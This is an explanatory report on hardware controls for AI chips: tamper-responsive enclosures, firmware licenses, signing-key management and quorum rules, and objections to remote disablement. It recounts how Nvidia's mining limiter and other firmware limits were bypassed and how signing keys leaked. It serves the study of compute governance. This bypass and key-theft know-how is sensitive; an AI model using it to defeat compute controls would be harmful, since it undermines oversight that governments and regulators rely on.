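The best evidence comes from devices that banks and governments use to protect cryptographic keys. FIPS 140, a security standard used by the US and Canadian governments, grades them on four levels, the highest of which requires an enclosure that detects and responds to intrusion. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held that rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting its software, without having to open the case.

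One of the Private Machines products is a complete server, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes as the first of its kind certified at FIPS 140 Level 4. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists a newer model, the ENFORCER R2, as awaiting review under the current version of the standard that September. An enclosure can protect something as large as a server, although eight B200 chips would add almost 10 kilowatts of heat. A FIPS 140 validation does not by itself show that a chip can resist someone taking it apart. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports a validation for the H100, but it concerns the chip's encryption.

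The absence of publicly known breaches is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. Makers keep most of their defenses secret, so outsiders cannot judge them, and a state that had broken them would have good reason not to disclose it. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably compromise the best current enclosures. They add that the cost of compromising each additional device, which matters most for a limit on large training runs, is hard to estimate.

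Today's AI servers have much less protection. Research from 2025, discussed in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), found that attackers with physical access could defeat leading confidential-computing systems. In 2026, Ansari still described sophisticated physical attacks as generally outside what such systems are meant to resist.

Ansari concludes that governance hardware should make cheating too expensive for companies and non-state groups, and leave detectable evidence when a state cheats. That is a sensible standard for a treaty whose members want to stay in it. If a state broke the rules openly, other governments would already know, so the chips' controls would have to resist tampering long enough for them to respond.

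Some researchers would rely more on the data center's physical security than on the chip's. Onni Aarne's talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could verify. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards and inspections, and does not rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, the result of a three-week research project, describes a system of cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The system is meant to stop secret communication from a guarded site, and an owner who expelled the guards could remove it.

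### Has anyone tested an enclosure on AI chips?

No one has published an independent test of how well a tamper-responsive enclosure around working AI chips resists attack. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing protections had not been extensively tested on such hardware, and suggested testing with reprogrammable chips as a stand-in if chip designers would not cooperate. Petrie and Aarne estimated that adapting tamper-evident methods to AI data centers would take 2 to 10 person-years, ideally including attacks by an outside team. CNAS had already recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of current AI chips.

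At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. A recruitment post by jonathan h claims that the enclosures prevent nanometer-scale changes to a chip, but it offers no test results.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more open trial, now planned, in which an independent team will try to deceive two servers, each with eight H100s, while the servers run real work. The host institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the defenses fail. The trial tests claims about how and where the chips are used, so it could expose weaknesses in the reporting without settling how much it costs to break into a sealed chip.

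## What happened when companies sold hardware with firmware limits?

Companies have sold hardware with deliberate limits for decades. The closest precedent for a limit on AI chips is the limiter Nvidia added to its gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining. It was supposed to detect mining and leave all other work unaffected, and many of the cards' owners could make money by defeating it.

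### Halving the speed of mining

The cryptocurrency Ethereum then paid people, called miners, whose computers solved mathematical puzzles. Gaming GPUs are good at these puzzles, so miners bought them in bulk and gamers struggled to find any. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its RTX 3060, due on 25 February 2021, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the hash rate, the number of puzzle attempts per second. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards, called CMP, that could not display graphics.

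Ethereum mining was easy to single out and slow down with NVIDIA's limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explains that mining consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations, unlike games or even other heavy computing. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else by mistake. Miners also could not get around it by changing the mining calculation, because the Ethereum network would have rejected their answers.

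Halving a card's mining speed made it less profitable for miners without making it useless. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day, which would pay back its $329 list price in 66 days. If half the speed meant half the profit, that would take 132 days, which a miner might still accept.

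### The driver that Nvidia could not recall

On the day of the announcement, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners could remove the limit from every RTX 3060 by hacking a single driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls a card. Nvidia replied that the limit did not depend on the driver alone, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it.

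Reports of successful hacks soon appeared, but Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, points out that some of the miners involved were mining a different coin, which Nvidia had not limited. Nvidia itself caused the first real failure in March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, when it released a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiter's code. Notebookcheck reports that the driver raised the RTX 3060's hash rate from 25 million to between 45 and 50 million hashes per second.

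The handshake did not help, because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia took the driver off its website, but people already had copies. As Smith observed, the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it. The damage was limited because a separate check on how the card was connected to the computer still worked, and because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux.

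Petrie warns that owners could exploit a flawed signed release for AI chips for just as long, unless the chips had since begun to require a newer version.

After Nvidia's redesign in May 2021, new cards had firmware that refused drivers older than version 466.71. This minimum could not have excluded the faulty driver by number alone, because that driver was version 470.05, from a development series that Nvidia numbered ahead of its public releases. A chipmaker would do better to give each release a separate security number that rises only when a release fixes a flaw. The redesign also did not change the RTX 3060 cards that Nvidia had already sold.

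### From half speed to full speed

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed on the affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the first limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the faulty driver | Up to 100% in some setups |
| May 2021 | Nvidia puts a second version on newly made cards | About 50% |
| 15 August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly bypasses it | 68–70% |
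| 7 May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash fully bypasses it | 100%, except on two newer models |
| Some weeks later | NiceHash bypasses most of the third version, used on those two models | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter | 100% |

The second version lasted about three months before the partial bypass and almost a year before the full one. The third lasted only a few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

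Even the partial bypass reduced the number of cards miners needed. Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that the RTX 3060 Ti computed around 60 million hashes per second without the limit and up to 41 million with the bypass. To match 1,000 unrestricted cards, a miner would have needed 2,000 cards limited to half speed, or about 1,460 running NBMiner. The program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers, which suggests that it avoided triggering the limiter without breaking the signature checks.

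TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports independent confirmation of the full bypass. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ had stolen data from Nvidia, including signing certificates, and demanded that the company remove the limiter. No public evidence links the theft to NiceHash's method.

Other miners avoided the limiter without breaking it. Some mined Ethereum and a second coin at once, which used the card's full capacity. The flagship RTX 3090 never had the limit, nor did RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards made before May 2021. Digital Trends' *This crafty crypto mining hack bypasses Nvidia's LHR limiter* describes unofficial RTX 3060 cards sold in China whose chip let them mine at full speed.

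Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later, in an ordinary driver update. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) described the limiter as practically pointless by then.

### Did more cards reach gamers?

Nobody has measured how many cards the limiter kept miners from buying. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* states that over 80% of the current-generation gaming cards the company shipped that quarter had the limit. This figure doesn't show who bought the cards, though TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it as a sign that most had gone to gamers. A miner could still profit from a card running at half or 70% speed.

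Sales of the CMP mining cards are slightly better evidence. If the limiter had made gaming cards unattractive to miners, they should have switched to CMP cards. Nvidia expected $400 million in CMP sales that quarter but got $266 million, then forecast a "minimal contribution" from them in future. Falling cryptocurrency prices could also explain some of the shortfall. They were the main reason gaming cards became easier to buy in 2022, when miners may have been selling their spare GPUs (Fortune, 2022).

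### Intel's locked features

Intel tried a different kind of limit that didn't require the chip to recognize any particular work. In 2010 it sold a $99 Pentium processor with 1 megabyte of its fast memory switched off, along with Hyper-Threading, which lets each core handle two tasks at once. A buyer could pay $50 for a code, enter it in a small program and restart the computer with both features working. Intel's server verified the code, according to TechPowerUp. Intel extended the scheme to more processors in 2011. It ended the scheme in 2013, according to WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service*.

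Intel On Demand, the later version for server processors, is closer to an AI chip license. It locked extra circuits that speed up jobs such as encryption and moving data, along with SGX, Intel's protected environment for software. Box (2021), in *Documentation*, a set of Linux driver changes by an Intel engineer, describes the process:

1. The owner loads a certificate containing a key into protected memory on the processor.
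2. The owner loads a token for the feature they have bought.
3. The processor's own hardware uses the key to check the token.
4. If the token is valid, the feature becomes available after the processor has been off and on again.

The processor could also keep a usage meter. Intel (2022) documents one that counts in seconds by default, with separate counts for each licensed feature and for the total time the processor has been on. Customers could pay once for permanent use or pay according to the meter. The processor could sign a statement confirming its license records and meter readings.

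Intel had already put signed licenses, protected memory, usage meters and attestation into a commercial processor, and Petrie's design for AI chips needs many of the same parts. However, Intel's meter was for billing, and its documentation does not describe a processor that stops when an allowance runs out. The locked features were also extras, so a processor without a license still did its main job.

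No bypass of either Intel scheme became widely known. This is only weak evidence that they were secure, because an attacker had little to gain. The 2010 upgrade cost $50, and a company that disliked On Demand could buy a different processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that many companies disliked it because they felt they were paying twice for circuits they already owned. TechRadar reports that cloud companies refused to pay the fees. In November 2025 Intel archived the project's public documentation, which suggests that it has abandoned On Demand.

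### When the contract does most of the work

IBM has been much more successful with firmware limits on its mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use. It often delivers a machine with more processors than the customer has paid for. When the customer needs more capacity, IBM issues a configuration record for that machine, and the firmware switches on the extra processors, permanently or for a set period. Customers have a strong incentive to get around these limits, because the price of much mainframe software depends on how much capacity they use. But they depend on IBM for repairs and updates, and those who want usage-based prices must send IBM regular reports, which it can audit.

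A dispute that began in 2009 tested the contracts. IBM sold some mainframe processors, physically the same as its full-price ones, at a discount on the condition that they ran only certain kinds of work, such as Java programs and some database tasks. Neon Enterprise Software, a Texas company, began selling zPrime, a program that got around the technical limit and moved other work onto the discounted processors. IBM warned customers that using zPrime could breach their agreements, and the two companies sued each other. Under a 2011 settlement, Neon withdrew the program and its customers had to remove it.

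Nvidia uses both technical measures and contracts to protect its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one physical GPU. Each virtual machine borrows a license from a license server, and Nvidia's software slows down any machine that can't get one. In 2021 a hobbyist published a tool that made this software treat many older gaming cards as professional ones. Others later wrote programs that imitate the license server. These tools are popular with people who run servers at home. A hospital or bank has more reason to pay, because it wants Nvidia's support and could be sued for breach of contract.

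Nvidia also restricts the gaming cards themselves. The driver for the RTX 4090, a card released in 2022, prevented the cards from sending data directly to each other, which slowed AI work spread over several cards. In 2024, tiny corp, a start-up that builds AI computers from gaming cards, published a modified driver that restored direct transfers. The RTX 4090 also performs a common type of AI arithmetic at half the rate its circuits otherwise reach, and no public tool has removed that limit. Nvidia does not explain how it enforces the lower rate, but the enforcement is presumably in the chip itself.

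In 2017 Nvidia added a clause to its gaming driver license that prohibited use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. A large Western cloud company would probably comply with the clause, but O'Gara and colleagues mention assembly lines that converted gaming cards for AI data centers despite it.

| Product | Limit | Main protection | Who wanted to avoid it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
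| Nvidia's mining limiter | Ethereum mining at half speed | Workload detection and signed software | Miners | Fully bypassed on most models within about a year |
| Intel's 2010 upgrades and On Demand | Extra processor features | Intel's server in 2010, signed tokens checked by the chip in On Demand | Customers who objected to paying | No widely known bypass, but both schemes ended |
| IBM mainframes | Active processors, and the work that cheaper ones could do | Firmware, contracts, usage reports and support | Companies with large software bills | zPrime bypassed the workload limit until the settlement |
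| Nvidia's virtual GPU software | Sharing one GPU between virtual machines | License server, contracts and support | Mostly home users | Bypassed by hobbyists, but businesses still pay |
| RTX 4090 direct transfers | Data sent from card to card | Driver | Small AI developers | Bypassed with a modified driver |
| RTX 4090 arithmetic | Half speed for one type of AI calculation | Probably the chip | AI developers | No public bypass |

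### Would an AI chip license hold up better?

The history of the mining limiter supports Petrie's view that an on-off license would probably be simpler to build. A chip without a valid license stops whatever program it is running, so users could not get around the license by disguising the work or by any equivalent of mining two coins at once.

But a mistaken release like Nvidia's would undermine a license just as badly. Engineers need test versions of firmware without the license check, and one could reach the public with a valid signature. The license could name the oldest firmware it accepts, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, but that wouldn't stop firmware that never reads the license. A better precaution is to sign test versions with a separate key that chips sold to customers don't accept. Building the check into the chip's circuits, as in Petrie's security blocks, would also protect it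 from a mistaken firmware release.

Licenses would also not affect chips made without them. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, compares governance controls on chips to the digital locks on films and games, and points out that an adversary would use other chips if some capable ones lacked the controls. Miners likewise used unofficial and older cards that lacked the limits.

A per-run cap is more like the mining limiter if it relies on recognizing training. Miners got around Nvidia's limiter even though it only had to detect one fixed puzzle, and an AI developer can change almost everything about how a model trains. Nobody has systematically tested the training classifiers in Ansari's survey against users who disguise their work. FlexHEGs' shared logs would avoid some of this problem because they track data between chips.

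Attackers would also have more to gain from unlocking AI chips. Smith estimated that removing the limit from an RTX 3060 was worth about $2.50 a day. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, unlocking one is worth $48 a day, and unlocking 10,000 is worth $480,000 a day. A government might value them far more. Rohlf expects an adversary to invest much more in defeating export controls on chips than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones. He therefore wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, whereas NiceHash's program worked on any number of cards at no extra cost.

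The defenses could be stronger too. Nvidia had commercial reasons to want the limiter to work. Smith notes that its mining cards sold for higher prices, and that fewer gaming cards in mining would mean fewer cheap used ones on the market later. But Nvidia had already been paid for each card by the time a miner unlocked it. If its permission to export AI chips depended on the controls, a failure would cost it far more, so it would have reason to spend more on preventing one. There is some precedent in commercial hardware. Rohlf says the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that protects its keys, has largely withstood recent attacks.

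The controls would also need to last longer than Nvidia's limiter did. Its second version had to work for only 16 months, until Ethereum ended mining, and it was bypassed four months before then. An AI chip is useful for about three years. The manufacturer can push fixes to honest owners during that time, but a smuggler with a working bypass has no reason to install them. Contracts wouldn't stop smugglers either, since IBM could enforce its contracts against zPrime users only because it knew who they were and could take them to court.

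## What if the signing keys are stolen, lost or used to lock owners out?

Someone who stole an authority's signing key could unlock chips without breaking into any of them. Signing a license takes a fraction of a second, so unlocking 100,000 chips would take little more effort than unlocking one. If the authority loses the key, nobody can renew a license. The authority can also stop chips whose owners have broken no rule by withholding its signature. In *Resourced Authority*, whoever controls the key controls the chips, because the signed license is both the decision to allow computing and the means of enforcing it.

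| Failure | Who suffers | How quickly | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief issues unlimited licenses | Everyone who relies on the limit, but not the chips' owners | At once, if the thief or a customer has chips | Only on chips whose owners accept a new key |
| A thief signs false firmware | Everyone who relies on the limit, and owners if the firmware spies on them or stops their chips | As soon as someone installs it | Only if the chip can still accept a repair |
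| An accident or attack destroys the keys | Every owner | Within one license period, or at the next restart in some designs | Yes, with a backup or a way to install a new key |
| The authority refuses to renew | The owners it targets | Within one license period | Yes, by issuing licenses, but the lost work stays lost |

### Why stolen keys are hard to replace

In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could respond to the theft of a license-signing key by releasing firmware that contains a new public key. Honest owners would install it, but a smuggler would keep the old firmware and get licenses from the thief. The authority might not notice the theft, because the thief could sign licenses on a private computer and the chips would check them offline.

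Petrie's security blocks have the public key built into their wiring so that nobody can set it wrongly after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. This also means the key can't be replaced if the matching private key is stolen, so the chip will accept licenses signed with the stolen key for as long as the chip works.

A stolen firmware key is even more dangerous, because a thief could sign firmware that ignores licenses or harms the chip's owner. If the thief gave that firmware the highest possible version number, rollback protection would make the chip reject every genuine repair as out of date. The chip might recover if it could revoke the stolen key and a second key were still safe. Nvidia's brief says the H100's boot system can revoke signing keys. The flexHEG design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor,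 so false firmware could not make the enclosure destroy the chip.

Destroying the keys would shut the chips down instead of only limiting them. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that would leave $30 billion of equipment idle. With the firmware design, the manufacturer could install a new key for the regulator, provided it still had its own key. If the keys were hardwired and had no backup, the shutdown would be permanent.

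### Keys that have leaked

Computer hardware companies have often lost control of signing keys. The data that Lapsus$ stole from Nvidia in February 2022 included two certificates for signing Windows drivers and programs. Malware signed with them appeared within days, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that Windows still accepted them for drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* reports that the certificate behind one malicious driver has since been revoked, but that revocation happens only after someone notices the abuse and alerts Microsoft. Windows used the stolen certificates to verify software, so they would not have unlocked a check inside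 a GPU.

A theft from the computer maker MSI in spring 2023 is a closer parallel. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that a ransomware group released 1.5 terabytes of MSI's data. The data included four private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a PC's firmware at startup, and 27 keys for signing firmware images. The Boot Guard keys affected 116 devices, and the image-signing keys affected 57.

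Manufacturers fuse a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key into the hardware, where it is hard to change. When keys leaked, Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* quoted security experts who warned that the effects could last for years. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani still found newly released firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys, some of them from the MSI theft or from a 2022 leak that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. On devices already sold, the leaked keys have in effect not been revoked.

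Secure Boot on PCs depends on a master key called the Platform Key, which each manufacturer is supposed to create for itself. In the case known as PKfail, several manufacturers carelessly shipped products that trusted test keys from the firmware supplier AMI, even though the keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys appeared on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, in 2022, according to TechSpot. A four-character password protected the file, as Schneier (2024) notes in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*, and researchers at the security company Binarly found it in January 2023.

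The response was slow. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) reports that manufacturers were first notified in May 2024 and that the problem was made public in July, 18 months after Binarly found the key. About 10% of the firmware Binarly examined was affected. Unlike a fused key, a Platform Key can be changed by a firmware update, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases. Older machines were worse off. Intel, for example, replied that it no longer supported its affected products.

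An authority licensing AI chips would have fewer keys to protect than the PC industry and more reason to protect them. But the PC industry's leaks had ordinary causes, such as a careless upload or a test key left in a finished product. Google's researchers were able to forge updates to the internal code of AMD's processors without a leaked key, because AMD had built in an example key from a published standard.

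### Protecting, dividing and replacing keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that creates a key, keeps it inside and signs messages on request. This makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends requests to the HSM can obtain signatures without seeing the key. Once the operators shut the intruder out, they can no longer get signatures, whereas someone with a copy of the key can go on signing indefinitely.

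Firmware keys are easier to protect this way because the manufacturer needs them only a few times a year. It could keep them in a vault and require several people to be present. License keys are in constant use. Petrie's own example of a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks and two renewals a day, would require:

10^6 chips × 10^3 blocks × 2 = 2 × 10^9 licenses a day ≈ 23,000 a second

No official could review requests at that rate, so software would have to approve them, and a thief might attack the software instead of the HSM. An HSM that counted the licenses it had signed for each chip could at least refuse to sign an abnormal number.

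Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft unlocks only one batch. Suppose an authority has a million chips and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen. With one key, there is a 1% chance that a thief could unlock all million chips. With 100 keys for batches of 10,000, the chance of losing at least one key is about 63% if the thefts are independent, but the loss would usually be one or two keys, which unlock 10,000 or 20,000 chips. The average number of unlocked chips is 10,000 in both cases. Separate keys therefore make a small loss more likely and a total loss less likely, but they help little if they are all stored in one building. Among PC makers, Matrosov and Pagani found 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's.

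Key rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, limits how long stolen keys stay useful if nobody notices the theft. It requires the chip to keep a list of trusted keys that someone has the power to change. In a flexHEG, an update could add or remove signers, so a thief with enough keys could remove the legitimate ones. Petrie and Aarne would allow different kinds of update to require different numbers of signatures, so a change to the list could need more signatures than a routine repair.

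Rotation also lets signers move to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on protecting digital assets, points out that signers can switch one at a time. However, an approval that includes even one older signature is only as secure as the older method.

### How many signatures should a chip require?

A quorum prevents a thief from authorizing an update or license with only one stolen key. The chip has a list of n authorized signers and requires valid signatures from at least k of them. In Petrie and Aarne's firmware procedure, the device ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each signer only once.

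Counting the signers' signatures requires a processor that can run a program, such as the one in a flexHEG. If the chip had only a simple circuit that recognizes one public key, the signers would instead have to hold shares of one private key and use them together to produce a single ordinary signature.

Suppose there are five keys, and each has an independent 5% chance of theft over some period. The chance that a thief gets at least three is:

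10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Suppose each key also has a 5% chance of being unavailable because its holder has lost it or refuses to use it. Three missing keys cause a lockout if the chip needs three signatures, but two are enough if it needs four.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
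| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but lockout more likely. The International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out of its 2025 election results, as Schneier (2025) recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to count the votes, and the system required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so the association had to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three. heise online's *WTF* observes that the group had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out.

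The table is too optimistic if the keys can fail together. If all five signers used the same model of HSM, and there was a 1% chance that a thief knew a flaw in it, the risk of theft under a three-of-five rule would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Lockouts can also share a cause. Two allied governments might refuse to sign for the same political reason, which would stop the chips under a four-of-five rule. Signers should therefore use different equipment and have different political interests, although governments with different interests will find it harder to agree.

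### Limits on the authority's power

The same arithmetic applies when the signers are governments. If a license needs every government's signature, any one of them can stop any chip. To protect against abuse, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests the opposite rule, under which a license from any one of several major states is enough. An owner would then lose the use of a chip only if all of them refused. But each state could also license its own chips for anything, and a thief would need only one state's key. This rule could help against smugglers or terrorists whom all the states oppose, but it could not hold the states themselves to a treaty.

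The report proposes making the rules hard to change but easier to extend. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign a new version. Each version would expire after, say, three months, but a majority could extend it. Without that option, one approver could refuse to sign anything until the others met its demands. In a worse case the report describes, a state secretly learns to bypass the controls on its own chips, then blocks all updates to disable everyone else's chips.

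If one signature were enough to extend an old version, a state could publicly approve a stricter version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centers, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but if there are only three approvers, two could still refuse any extension and make demands of the third.

The report also considers weighted voting. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it. States with fewer votes could reasonably fear a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by them, or one meant to force a leading AI developer to share its technology, so major states would probably insist on a veto.

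Records could make abuse easier to prove. An owner can show that an authority issued a license by producing the license. Petrie and Aarne expect that an authority would need evidence from every device containing the private key, including backups, to prove that it did not sign something. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each signer's key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that inspectors could look for missing numbers, but leaves the details to further research.

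A government that claimed to have lost 1,000 chips could use records of licensing decisions to show that nobody had licensed them since. An owner could use the same records to show a pattern of refusals, although an authority could avoid recording refusals by never replying. A public log of requests, with a deadline for each answer, would expose those delays but wouldn't restart the owner's chips.

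### Uses that nobody can switch off

With a baseline ruleset, a chip still allows a set of permitted uses after its license or firmware expires, which limits the effect of a refusal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this ruleset to a bill of rights.

The small-cluster exemption would allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be very dangerous. The chips would have to confirm the group's size and that its outside links were too slow for it to join a larger job. The size limit would be near the amount of computing that malicious actors could get anyway, for example from consumer graphics cards.

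The other version allows specific workloads an authority has signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. This could work on clusters of any size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that most chips serving AI models might then run without a license, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models.

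A mistake in a baseline ruleset is hard to repair because, to protect owners, the baseline has to keep working even if they refuse every update. An owner who found a loophole could let the license expire and keep exploiting it. An authority that could close the loophole without the owner's consent could also remove the uses the baseline protects.

If a baseline allowed groups of 128 chips but set the limit on their outside links too high, the owner of 100,000 chips could use low-communication training across them without a license. By the earlier estimate, this could match about 27,000 chips in a single cluster. An approved model could cause similar trouble if someone discovered a dangerous use for it years later. States that could approve their own workloads might also use that power to avoid the common rules.

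It would be safer to start with a narrow baseline and widen it later, because owners have a reason to install an update that gives them more freedom but not one that takes some away. Until someone widened it, though, a baseline that was too narrow would give owners little protection.

### A hospital in a trade dispute

A hospital might use a server with eight H100s, under 30-day licenses, to read scans. If the government that issues the licenses stopped renewing them for the hospital's country during a trade dispute, the server would keep working for another 15 days on average. Resuming renewals would restart the server immediately, but would not undo any harm to patients whose diagnoses were delayed.

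A small-cluster exemption would keep this server running. It might not help a hospital that rents computing from a cloud company, because the company's chips probably belong to a much larger cluster. To qualify, the company would have to move the hospital's work to a small group of chips with restricted outside links. Approving the workload itself would avoid that problem, but the approval would cover only one version of the software. Each time the supplier fixed a fault in the diagnostic model, the new version would need a new signature, perhaps from the government that had stopped renewing licenses.

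Long licenses are a simpler protection for small users. In five years at 40% utilization, eight H100s could perform:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a twentieth of the European threshold, so a regulator would risk little by licensing such a server for its whole working life. The regulator would have to watch for anyone collecting many of these servers, and it could not give a large cloud cluster the same kind of license.

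In a war, the signing sites could become targets. Under a four-of-five rule, an enemy that destroyed two of the five keys could eventually stop every chip that depended on them. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, which would make this harder but give thieves more places to attack. An enemy could also stop chips without reaching the keys, because the main version of the security blocks loses its allowance when the power goes off. An attack that cut both electricity and communications would leave those chips idle even after the power returned. A hospital with a backup generator would keep its server's allowance only if the server never lost power during the changeover.

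*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests separating chips for AI research from those that run finished systems, especially critical ones. Governments could have a veto over the research chips, while the other chips would fall back to a baseline that did not allow research. This would protect hospitals better than a single rule for every chip, but the separation would be hard to maintain because much of the computation in reinforcement learning looks like running finished systems for customers.

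## Why do chipmakers and buyers object to remote disablement?

A chip license lets someone other than the owner decide whether the chip keeps running. Nvidia rejects this in principle, and Chinese regulators have treated the possibility of it as a security risk. The US chip industry has also opposed a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check that their chips had not been diverted. Opponents use many of the same arguments against both licensing and the Act, although location reporting alone does not stop a chip from working.

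### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could use it against every chip that had it. Nvidia also argues that good security relies on several layers of defense, so that no single failure can bring down a system. The post lists equipment that contains Nvidia's GPUs, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar.

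Signing keys have leaked before, so the danger is real, but the proposals concern chips for AI data centers and would not cover much of the equipment on that list. A hospital that ran its diagnostic software on a data center server would still have reason to worry.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could read encrypted messages. Nvidia notes that researchers found fundamental flaws and that users lost confidence in the technology. The best-known flaw, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze published in 1994, is better evidence that such controls are hard to enforce than that they endanger owners. Each message carried a field that helped the government find the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. After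 about 65,000 attempts, a user could expect to find a forged field that passed the check, and could then encrypt messages that the government could not read. The flaw gave hackers no access to users' messages.

The post also mentions Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws made public in 2018 that could let one program read another's data. Governments and companies worked together to fix them, and Nvidia argues that the law should keep requiring companies to fix weaknesses instead of creating them. Those flaws were accidents, whereas a license check would be a documented feature, though it could still contain an undiscovered flaw. CNAS, the think tank that proposed the operating license, argued that its scheme needed no secret monitoring or hidden way into the chip. Nvidia's objection to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent" therefore applies only partly to a license, since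 the buyer would know about it.

The second objection is that the owner would lose control. Nvidia accepts features such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A license is more like a brake that comes on unless the dealership sends a new code every month. The dealership could not stop the car mid-journey, but the driver would depend on the dealership even more.

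No redesign can fully answer this objection, because the purpose of a license is to let an authority refuse permission. Supporters of licensing can only limit that power or offer the owner something in return.

An Institute for Progress (IFP) essay by a co-author of the flexHEG reports takes the second approach. It compares AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had traveled. Chips that could prove how a company trained or tested a model, without revealing the model itself, would similarly help an honest company win customers. The essay also calls for the hardware design to be public so that independent researchers could look for backdoors.

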